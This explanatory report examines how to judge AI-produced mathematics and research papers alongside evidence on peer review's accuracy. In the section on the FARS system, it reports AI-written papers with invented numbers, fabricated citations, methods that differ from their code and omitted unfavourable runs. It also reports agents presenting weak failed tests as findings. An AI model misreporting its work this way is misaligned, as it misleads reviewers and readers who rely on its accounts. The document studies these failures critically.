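On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, written by an internal model. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Leech and colleagues' summary four days later, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%.

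OpenAI also disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was about 9%, or 6% counting only full solutions. Such figures are often missing. In his 2026 lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao described a basic flaw in much of the evidence used in public debate about what AI can do in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom take this remark as a reason to fix the list of problems beforehand.

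Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost about the same, the 4,000 attempts bring the cost to between $1,100 and $11,000 for each of the 372 problems. Even $11,000 is far less than a mathematician's salary for a year spent on one problem.

About 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof. OpenAI's smaller August release had formal proofs for all ten of its problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. At the pace of First Proof's second batch, refereeing the 722 papers in the larger release would take about 1,100 expert-days, or 37 working days for all thirty referees. The true figure would be higher, since some of the papers are many times longer than anything in that batch.

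By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in advanced mathematics. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems, although an outside programmer had replicated the check of the zeta proof.

Some results also depended on others in the release. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The question had been open since 1970, when mathematicians settled it for whole-number solutions. The proof relies on two other papers in the release. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

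### Errors in human papers

Seventeen withdrawals and repairs among 722 papers amount to 2.4%, which seems low compared with the figures for human work. *From Euler to Today* (2025) describes an automated system that looked for mistakes in preprints. The system reported errors in 11.4% of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems and 9.6% of 23,761 on numerical analysis, as well as in seven works by Leonhard Euler.

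These percentages measure different things. A program searched all the human papers, whereas OpenAI's corrections include only what people and programs had found in four days. The program can also be wrong. If 5% of papers contain an error, and a program flags 90% of those and 7% of the sound ones, it will flag about 11% of all papers, most of them wrongly. A fair comparison would run the same program on both collections and have specialists check a random sample of the flagged papers.

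The human figures are a sensible standard. Mathematicians have long relied on a literature that contains some wrong papers, so an AI-written collection can be useful without being perfect. A complete formal proof whose statement people have checked is already more reliable than an ordinary published proof.

### Sorting the major results from the rest

Within days, mathematicians picked out the most striking results, including the 199-page zeta paper. The zeros of the zeta function govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver that narrows towards the edge of the region where they might lie. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

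By 8 October, the number theorist Frank Calegari had called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" and remarked that nobody had expected to see it without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues quote him in an assessment that considers several kinds of merit separately. They rate the theorem's significance as unprecedented and its practical use as nil. On originality, they cite the comment "nothing much", because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. By contrast, the heat-equation proof in First Proof's second batch used a new argument to prove a result of moderate interest. An evaluator who required both a new idea and an important theorem would have rejected the two results.

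By early December, AI systems had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which implies that all these zeros have real part exactly 1/2 and so includes October's zeta theorem as a special case. The October theorem was still an important discovery, but in a ranking of theorems by what they add to present knowledge, it would now be far below its earlier place at the top.

Evaluators who want to rank hundreds of results need something quicker than a specialist's essay on each. They could count how often papers mention each problem. This takes little work, and if they rank the problems before a new result appears, nobody can adjust the ranking to favour it.

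Fame is an imperfect measure of importance. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture says that a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant is a non-zero constant. It is famous, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* observes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which was still open in November. A count of mentions would give the counterexample credit for both cases, and would give no credit to an answer to a question that nobody had thought to ask.

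AI models can also rank problems by importance. Of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release, 90, or about a quarter, are among the 500 that one AI-made list ranks highest in all of mathematics. Leech and colleagues identified at least three results, less than 1% of the total, as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The two standards give such different counts that calling a result "important" means little without saying which standard was used. An AI ranking may also reflect the count of mentions, since the models learned about mathematics from the same papers.

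Specialists can choose the problems before anyone attempts them. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom selected 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, based on their mathematical interest and difficulty. The AI systems had to give their answers in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Solving a problem on this list is much better evidence of an excellent output than solving an Erdős problem picked for being easy. However, the selection depends heavily on one person's taste, and it had to be made by someone who knew the whole collection.

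Later use is probably the best measure of a theorem's importance, because it shows which theorems other mathematicians need. It normally takes time to appear, but the zeta paper had a follow-up almost at once, and four other papers in OpenAI's release cite it. Those four citations also show how mass production could make this measure unreliable. If one system writes hundreds of papers that cite one another, citation counts will rise even if nobody outside the release uses the results.

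### Proofs that nobody reads

Leech and colleagues ask whether 6 October was the biggest single day in the history of mathematics. The case is strong if mathematics is a store of true theorems, since people had failed for decades to prove several of the theorems proved that day.

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, 1979) argues that mathematicians come to believe a proof by reading it, explaining it to one another, and using it in other work. Long machine-made verifications can't gain acceptance this way, it argues, because nobody wants to read them. The paper cites Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which their colleagues ignore. On this view, another few hundred unread papers would clutter the literature more than they would add to knowledge.

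Lean weakens the part of the argument about belief, because people can now have excellent reasons to accept a proof they haven't read. The part about use holds only for some theorems. Many papers prove results by assuming the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, so a proof of it would make all those results unconditional, even if nobody understood the proof. An isolated conjecture has no such consequences, so the value of its proof lies mostly in the ideas, which are useful only once someone reads it.

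OpenAI seems to accept that readers matter. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it describes rules for revising and citing the papers, drawn up with advice from a group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It also promises better citations and exposition in future releases.

Mark Braverman, a Princeton computer scientist, thinks mathematicians should decide what they want from their subject instead of waiting to see what happens to it. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that theorems get their significance from the value people assign to them. Mathematicians used to judge a result mostly by whether it overcame a notorious obstacle. Now that AI can overcome such obstacles on demand, he says, they have to decide openly which questions deserve attention. He doesn't regard this as unfairly moving the goalposts, just as appraisers would be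 right to cut the price of gold as soon as someone invented alchemy.

Difficulty was a tolerable proxy for importance when proofs took a lot of work, because people seldom spent years on a question that nobody cared about. An AI system can spend three hours on such a question, so difficulty is now a weaker sign of importance. A long-unsolved problem may turn out to have been merely neglected, as Feng and colleagues found.

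Braverman's comparison with gold has a limit, though. Gold would conduct electricity just as well if its price fell, and a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis would support the same theorems however little effort it took. Mathematicians can also be wrong about what will turn out to be useful, which would be hard to explain if importance depended only on what they decide to value. Their judgement is most clearly needed when a theorem has no consequences yet and they have to decide whether to spend time on it.

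All these rankings start from a problem that someone has already posed. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding new conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving theorems. When they published the second batch, they had no concrete proposal for testing whether an AI system could produce interesting conjectures, definitions or frameworks.

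## How well experts pick out the best human research

Mathematicians have only begun to rank AI-made theorems by importance, but scientists have long ranked one another's work. In *peer review*, specialists read a paper or a funding proposal and advise an editor, a conference or a funder on whether to accept it. Decades of these decisions provide a baseline for judging any other evaluator.

Researchers can check whether two groups of experts choose the same work, and whether the chosen work later proves valuable. Agreement is easier to measure but doesn't guarantee good judgement. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, point out that two committees could agree perfectly by choosing the papers with the most references. Experts can also reject poor work reliably but struggle to rank good work, so a single figure for the accuracy of peer review may hide how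 well they identify the best work.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference whose reviewing Leike cites, has twice directly measured how often its reviewers agree. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the selection that year, chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but both accepted only 22. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, they would have rejected about three-quarters.

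*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2014 experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), and one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Decisions were no less consistent than in 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

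Committees also choose a few accepted papers for special presentation as "orals" or "spotlights", and the rest become posters. The table counts each paper once for every committee that gave it the status in the left column.

| One committee's decision | Papers | Other committee chose oral or spotlight | Other committee chose poster | Other committee rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
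| Spotlight | 48 | 6 (13%) | 16 (33%) | 26 (54%) |
| Poster | 347 | 22 (6%) | 148 (43%) | 177 (51%) |

Papers that one committee picked as spotlights were as likely as ordinary posters to be rejected by the other committee. The other committee accepted all six orals, but six is a very small number. In total, one committee singled out 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common, compared with about one expected by chance.

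Leike's figure of 94% agreement on the top papers seems to come from these choices, so it includes the papers that neither committee singled out. Beygelzimer and colleagues add that committees considered both a paper's scores and how widely it would appeal, which may make these choices more subjective than acceptance decisions.

The organisers asked committee members about papers on which the committees had disagreed. Members called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and preferred the other committee's in 7%. In some cases, one committee had found a wrong proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

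Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement by splitting the score that reviewer j gives paper i into three parts:

score = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here fᵢ is the opinion of paper i that all its reviewers share, bⱼ is reviewer j's general leniency, and εᵢⱼ is reviewer j's own opinion of paper i. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after a correction for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Adding reviewers averages out some of this variation, but each extra reviewer helps less.

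Cortes and Lawrence nevertheless warn against trying to remove all subjectivity. They argue that if committees are going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, because otherwise every committee could reject the same type of paper. An unusual paper may benefit more from a second chance with different reviewers than from a consistent first decision.

### Reviewing forty thousand papers

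ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so outsiders can estimate how much reviewers agree without a second committee. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied reviewers' first ratings for the conferences of 2023 to 2027. The number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458, and the estimated correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19. In simulated conferences based on these ratings, a paper in the top tenth had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and 25% in 2027. The top tenth here means the papers that a large number of independent reviewers would prefer, and those reviewers could still be wrong.

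Reviewers don't seem to have become more erratic, since ratings of the same paper varied slightly less between 2023 and 2025. But different papers' ratings also moved closer together. The share of ratings that meant "clear accept" fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, either because outstanding papers were rarer or because reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks. The drop in 2027 came mostly from changes to the review process. ICLR used four rating levels instead of six, and papers had about three reviews each instead of nearly four.

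The 2027 figures imply that the average of three reviews correlates at about 0.65 with the quality that reviewers collectively perceive. In the normal model of best-of-n selection, the highest-scoring of 1,000 papers would then have about a one in four chance of being among the best 0.5%. The coarse rating scale makes the real chance somewhat lower.

Other recent studies report less pessimistic results. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used ICLR's final scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how often two committees would disagree. It found disagreement on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. That range may be too low, because the same method gave 21.9% for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where the comparable true figure was 26.6%.

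The two ICLR studies are compatible, because final scores come after reviewers have read the authors' replies and discussed the paper. Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in final scores either. But discussion can make reviewers on one committee agree without making them more accurate. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) mentions reviewers who raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private.

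In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examined the text of reviews at ICLR, NeurIPS and a reviewing service for language research. They measured how much the reviews contained, how far authors could act on them and how closely they referred to the paper, and found no consistent decline in the typical review. But a review can be thorough and useful to the author without helping a committee tell the best paper from the tenth best.

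### Review scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers identified bad papers well but struggled to identify good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

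Part of this difference is a statistical effect called *restriction of range*. A score predicts less within a group already selected by that score, because the group's members have similar scores. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives an example from pilot training. Scores on an entry test correlated with success at 0.64, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

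The same effect can be estimated for NeurIPS. Suppose that scores and logged citations are normally distributed with an overall correlation of 0.3, and that the conference accepts the quarter of papers with the highest scores. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among the rejected papers, which matches the observed value, and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed correlation among accepted papers is 0.05, about two standard errors lower. Restriction of range therefore explains some of the gap between the two groups, but the scores probably also became less informative about citations near the top.

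### Papers that leading journals rejected

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*, in 2003 and 2004. The three journals published 62 of them, and other journals later published 757. Papers with better reviews generally had more citations, but at least one of the three journals had rejected each of the 14 most-cited papers. Editors had rejected 12 of those 14 without sending them to reviewers, as *The BMJ*'s executive editor notes in her response to the study (Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*).

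Siler and his co-authors suggest that journals have trouble with exceptional or unconventional work. The 14 rejections are weaker evidence of a bias than they look, because the journals accepted so few papers. If they had picked 62 of the 819 eventually published papers at random, they would still have missed all 14 about a third of the time. But the rejections are strong evidence that the journals could not reliably recognise such papers. If each of the 14 had had a 50% chance of acceptance, the journals would have missed them all only about once in 16,000 times.

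Bloom argues that critics blame peer review for editors' decisions. Reviewers assess whether a study was done properly and supports its conclusions, while editors choose what will interest their readers. She adds that *The BMJ* looks for papers that could affect clinical practice, not papers that will be cited often. That is a fair defence of the journal, but it means that rejection by *The BMJ* is weak evidence of a paper's importance to science in general.

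Ecology journals seem to have done better. For *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) asked authors where they had sent their papers before publication, and got 10,580 usable answers. A paper that ended up in the most-cited tenth of its journal had been 23% as likely as an ordinary paper to be rejected without review, and 41% as likely to be rejected after review. The survey left out manuscripts that were never published, and authors seem to have under-reported rejections.

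A smaller study, *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, supports the same conclusion. Manuscripts that the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* rejected and other journals published averaged about 14 citations, compared with 34 for papers the journal published itself.

These results are consistent with the medical study. Paine and Fox looked at the top 10% of papers within each journal, whereas the 14 medical papers were the top 2% of all the papers the authors eventually published. Editors could be fairly good at recognising strong papers and still miss most of the exceptional ones.

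### Recognising original work

In 2014 NeurIPS also asked reviewers to say, yes or no, whether each paper was "different enough from typical submissions to potentially have a major impact". The correlation between the two committees' answers was 0.27, about half of the 0.55 for ordinary quality scores, so reviewers agreed less about originality than about quality. But the answers had a correlation of 0.16 with accepted papers' later citations, which is weak, though stronger than the correlation for quality scores.

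The best predictor was reviewers' stated confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence think reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use. If so, an important paper may be at a disadvantage when its ideas are unfamiliar and hard to explain.

Authors may know something about their papers that reviewers miss. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that authors' rankings of their own submissions to ICML 2023, another machine-learning conference, predicted citations better than review scores did, though this could be because authors promote their favourites more. However, in a survey at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors who ranked the same joint papers disagreed roughly a third of the time about which was better.

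None of this measures bias against novelty. An experiment to test for it would randomly assign reviewers proposals that are similar in merit but differ in novelty, so that reviewers couldn't choose the familiar ones. It would be hard to establish that the proposals have similar merit, because nobody has yet done the work they describe.

### Grant scores and the research that followed

Grant reviewers have a harder task than journal reviewers, because they judge research before anyone has done it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks each application against others in its field, from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). In a 2015 paper reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, Li and Agha studied 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008.

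They compared grants from the same field and year, and allowed for applicants' earlier publications, grants, experience and institutions. A score that was worse by one standard deviation, or about ten points, went with 15% fewer citations. The drop was larger for exceptional papers:

- 16% fewer papers among the most-cited 5% of their year
- 19% fewer among the top 1%
- 22% fewer among the top 0.1%

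The scores were most informative among the best-scored applications. Li and Agha see this as evidence against the idea that reviewers fail to reward risky projects that could be highly influential.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in output. Given one grant with above-average citations and one without, choosing by score would identify the more cited grant only 54% of the time. They suggest that the NIH could identify the best 20% of applications and choose among them by lottery.

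The two papers' findings are more compatible than their conclusions. Suppose scores and outcomes are normally distributed with a correlation of only 0.09, which is about what Fang and colleagues found. A score one standard deviation worse would then lower the chance of an outcome in the top 5% by about 17%, and in the top 0.1% by about 26%. Selecting grants by score can therefore make a real difference to the number of rare successes in a portfolio of thousands, even if the scores are nearly useless for comparing two grants.

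Lindner and Nakamura, who worked for the NIH centre that manages these reviews, think data from funded grants can't settle the question. In 2007 and 2008, 97% of funded applications had scores of 30 or better, so the data cover a very narrow range of scores, and Fang and colleagues' cut-off narrows it further. The few funded applications with poor scores were also unusual, because NIH staff had picked them as better than their scores suggested. Staff then negotiated changes to many projects, so the score often applied to a different plan from the one scientists carried out.

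Including rejected applications would create another problem, because money helps scientists publish. Funded projects would probably do better even if reviewers had chosen them at random. Li and Agha left out unfunded applications for this reason. Fang and colleagues' question is still sensible for a funder choosing among applications with good scores, but a poor result within that group doesn't show that reviewers can't recognise good proposals across the full range.

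### Citations as a measure of quality

Nearly all these studies treat citations as a sign of quality, but they are a flawed one. Citations accumulate slowly, as Cortes and Lawrence's seven-year wait illustrates, and some important work is overlooked for much longer. Biologists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance in peas until 1900.

Citations are also very unevenly distributed. In Li and Agha's data, the median grant led to 116 citations and the average grant to 291, because a small number of grants had far more than the rest. Results based on averages can therefore depend heavily on a few papers. Using medians or logarithms, as Cortes and Lawrence did, gives less weight to those papers, which are the ones that matter for studying rare excellent work.

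Acceptance itself affects how often a paper is cited. A paper in a prominent journal reaches more readers, and authors tend to prefer citing prominent journals. Rejected papers come out later and may have improved in the meantime. So when a journal's own papers are cited more than the ones it rejected, the journal may have chosen well, or publication there may have raised their citations. In the medical study this effect favours the journals, which makes their failure to publish any of the 14 most-cited papers more striking.

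Even a fair citation count would measure how much a paper is used rather than whether it is true. Lindner and Nakamura point out that scientists often cite whatever supports their own argument, and that some results with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be invalid or impossible to reproduce. A useful method or data set can also get more citations than a deeper idea.

### What a fair test would need

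A fair test of whether experts can recognise excellent work must separate their judgement from its effects on the work. Experts would first score a full range of proposals or papers. The organisers would then fund or publish some at random, including low-scoring ones, and leave the plans unchanged. Fang and colleagues' lottery would provide part of this evidence, but only for applications that reviewers had already placed in the top 20%.

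Years later, new experts would judge the results without knowing the original scores or where the work had appeared. They could use replications and evidence of practical use as well as citations. At least two independent groups should judge the work at each stage, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether a low correlation came from poor prediction or from disagreement about what counts as excellent.

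The test would also have to be large. If one paper in 100 is excellent, the 882 papers in the second NeurIPS experiment included about nine excellent ones, which is too few to measure what share of them reviewers can find. To estimate that share to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 100 excellent papers, or about 10,000 papers in all. ICLR now reviews four times that many a year, but to run this test it would have to accept some papers at random and wait a decade for the results.

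## AI-written papers and research ideas under review

Reviewers of human papers have always been able to treat good writing as some evidence of effort and thought. A clear, complete manuscript took weeks to write, and authors who hadn't thought a problem through often struggled to describe it. AI systems can now write a finished-looking manuscript about almost any result, so good presentation is much weaker evidence of either.

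Suppose that 10% of the papers sent to a journal are strong, and that 60% of the strong papers are well written but only 20% of the others. Then 25% of the well-written papers are strong. If authors use AI to improve their writing until 95% of the papers in both groups are well written, that figure falls to 10%, the same as for a paper picked at random. The research is no worse, but reviewers have to read further into each paper to judge it.

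The effect may already be stronger than this. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before review) and 28,000 review reports. Researchers who took up AI writing tools produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex writing used to be associated with better papers, but in papers written with AI it was associated with worse ones. Editors who still take sophisticated prose as a good sign would do better to ignore it.

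In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) call one result of the practice "polished mediocrity". In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI research tools, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) write that fluent manuscripts can hide unsupported claims, and that AI systems produce plausible work faster than they can show it to be right. Reviewers who can't rely on the writing may turn to the authors' names and institutions, but these don't help when the same AI system wrote every paper.

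### Reviewing 166 papers from one system

FARS, built by Analemma, is an AI system that chooses a research question, plans and runs experiments, and writes a paper without human help. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave it nine starting topics in machine learning and let it run for 417 hours. It wrote 166 papers for about $186,000, or $1,120 each. The researchers released every paper so reviewers could see the system's usual work as well as its best.

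Tang and colleagues had 583 volunteers and chose 88 with reviewing experience. Of these, 55 completed 282 valid reviews, covering 140 papers. Reviewers picked papers in their own field, and each paper had at most three reviewers. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had to check each one against its code, experiment logs and raw results. They used the ICLR conference's rating scale, on which 6 means good enough to accept, but with more lenient rules. A paper lost no marks for being short, and a well-tested negative result counted as a contribution.

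| Overall rating | Share of reviews | Share of these reviews reporting an integrity problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 17.7% | 2.0% |
| 8 or 10 | none | – |

The papers scored highest on presentation, averaging 2.46 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. But presentation mattered least to the overall rating, with a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.74 for contribution, so tidy manuscripts did not win these reviewers over. These reviewers had been warned what to look for, though, unlike conference reviewers with a normal workload.

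Sixteen papers had an average rating of 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Among the 95 papers with two or more reviewers, only two got a 6 from every reviewer. About 15% of the reviews of those 95 papers gave a 6. If reviewers had given sixes at random at that rate, one or two papers would have received only sixes. The reviews are therefore hardly any evidence that the system wrote a few clearly better papers, or that the reviewers could have identified them. Reviewers were also less confident when they gave a 6 (3.46 out of 5 on average) than when they gave a 0 (4.30).

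Three of the better-rated papers each received scores of 6, 6 and 4. One tested an explanation for why a method of reordering a language model's input works, and found the explanation insufficient. Another changed one part of a method for compressing language models and reported a modest gain in accuracy but a loss on another measure. The third proposed a rule for choosing which layers of a model should read the whole input. Reviewers praised all three for asking a clear question, but none is excellent.

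### What the source files added

Reviewers reported a breach of research integrity in 47 reviews, covering 39 of the 140 papers. Some papers contained numbers that nobody could trace to an experiment, described methods that differed from the code, or cited publications that don't exist. Others compared methods unfairly or left out unfavourable runs. Tang and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reviewers' comments and found that 44% of the reviews described at least one such problem, though reviewers treated many of these problems as ordinary weaknesses.

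A careful reader can look up a citation without the source files but needs them to check whether the program did what the manuscript describes. Tang and colleagues conclude that reviewers who see only the text would miss such errors. They are very likely right, but they had no comparison group working without the files, so they can't say how many errors the files exposed.

All the reviewers of the paper on choosing layers could open the same files, but only one raised integrity concerns.

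Integrity problems in the table seem mostly confined to low-rated papers, partly because a reviewer who discovers an invented result will lower the rating. Reviewers may also search a paper's logs less thoroughly when they like the paper. Someone looking for the best paper in a large collection should therefore audit the top candidates most thoroughly, whatever their ratings.

### Two papers marked by experts on the question

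Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers who knew far more about the question than a conference reviewer would. They gave an AI agent the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data have changed from what a model was built to handle. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. An author of the original paper then graded its work.

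The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the second paper scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents had read the literature, repaired their own computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

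Before the experiment, 12 collaborators had given a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. Two rejections are weak evidence against that estimate, since they would happen about half the time if each paper had a 30% chance. The collaborators also gave a 60% chance that the agents would find something of interest to the original authors, and the agents did.

These papers were poorly written, with clarity scores of 1 and 2 out of 4, even after the researchers had asked the agents for a more readable version. In this case the bad writing accurately signalled bad research. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, though Kirgis and colleagues consider the faults too plain for that to matter. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result. Developers have since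 released stronger models than either of these.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Reading a research idea takes much less time than carrying it out, so researchers would like to pick the best of many ideas from their written descriptions. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well that works. In an earlier study, they had collected ideas about prompting language models from 49 researchers and from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model long since superseded. Reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from the AI rated its ideas as more novel.

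For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from the AI agent. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
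|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started ahead and ended behind on every measure. With only 43 ideas, the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores almost certainly isn't. The optimizer's curse doesn't explain the larger fall, because Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random within each researcher's chosen topics instead of picking the highest-scoring ones.

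Reviewers' comments suggest a reason. When reviewers saw only the idea, many assumed the method would work, and one wrote that a paper's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Once there were results, they noticed missing comparisons, high costs and small gains. AI ideas also tended to call for more than a researcher could do. One proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which a reviewer found exciting. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer marked the paper down for that. Researchers dropped a human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas from the analysis didn't change the result.

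The most discouraging finding for selection is that an idea's scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated. For the AI ideas, excitement scores before and after execution had a moderately negative correlation. These correlations are very imprecise because each group had only about 20 ideas. But if the true correlation were 0.2, picking the top-rated idea from 1,000 would do about as well as a perfect judge picking from two or three. All the ideas in the study were about prompting, so we can learn little from it about fields where a good theorist can see that a plan must fail.

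### AI judges and familiar writing

If people have trouble judging ideas on paper, AI judges might do better or at least cost less. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges. For each of eight physics and astronomy projects, a human researcher and three AI models wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers and two AI models then scored the 32 plans out of 5 without being told who had written them.

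| Reviewer | Human-written plans | AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four people | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

People and AI models gave the human plans nearly the same marks, but the AI models scored the AI plans about a point higher than people did. The two AI reviewers didn't favour their own developer's models, since both gave their highest marks to plans by ChatGPT. Asking a model to score the plans before guessing who wrote them didn't remove the gap. The AI plans came from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, which were out of date when Liu and colleagues published. The AI reviewers were recent at the time, but newer models have since replaced them.

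The scoring guide may be partly responsible. Plans earned top marks under it for a logical sequence of steps "structured into coherent phases", and nearly all the AI plans had five neat phases. The gap was largest for structure and for lists of tools, and smallest for whether the methods suited the scientific goal. Both AI reviewers gave every DeepSeek plan 5 out of 5 for structure, so those scores could not distinguish an outstanding plan from a tidy one.

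In the same study, the human reviewers preferred the human researcher's plan to the AI versions where it was detailed and specialised. They favoured the human plan in five of the eight projects, while the AI reviewers favoured the AI plans in all eight. If the human reviewers were right, the AI reviewers passed over the best plans. But the four human reviewers often disagreed with one another and were among the study's authors, and eight projects is a very small sample.

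In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists with recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate hypotheses that 26 AI models had proposed for the puzzles in the scientists' own papers. In total, 5,259 scientists gave 25,139 sets of ratings. AI judges, including OpenAI's o4-mini with web search, then rated the hypotheses on the same nine-point scale. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure.

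The AI judges scored nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, whereas scientists marked weak ideas harshly. Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely helped. This narrow range is a serious fault when looking for rare work. The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the human authors' own (7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek R1, and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). Bao and colleagues consider the higher ratings unjustified, but the scientists in the survey didn't rate the human hypotheses, so the gap doesn't prove the judges wrong. Newer models have since replaced all these judges.

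According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), AI reviewers concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do.

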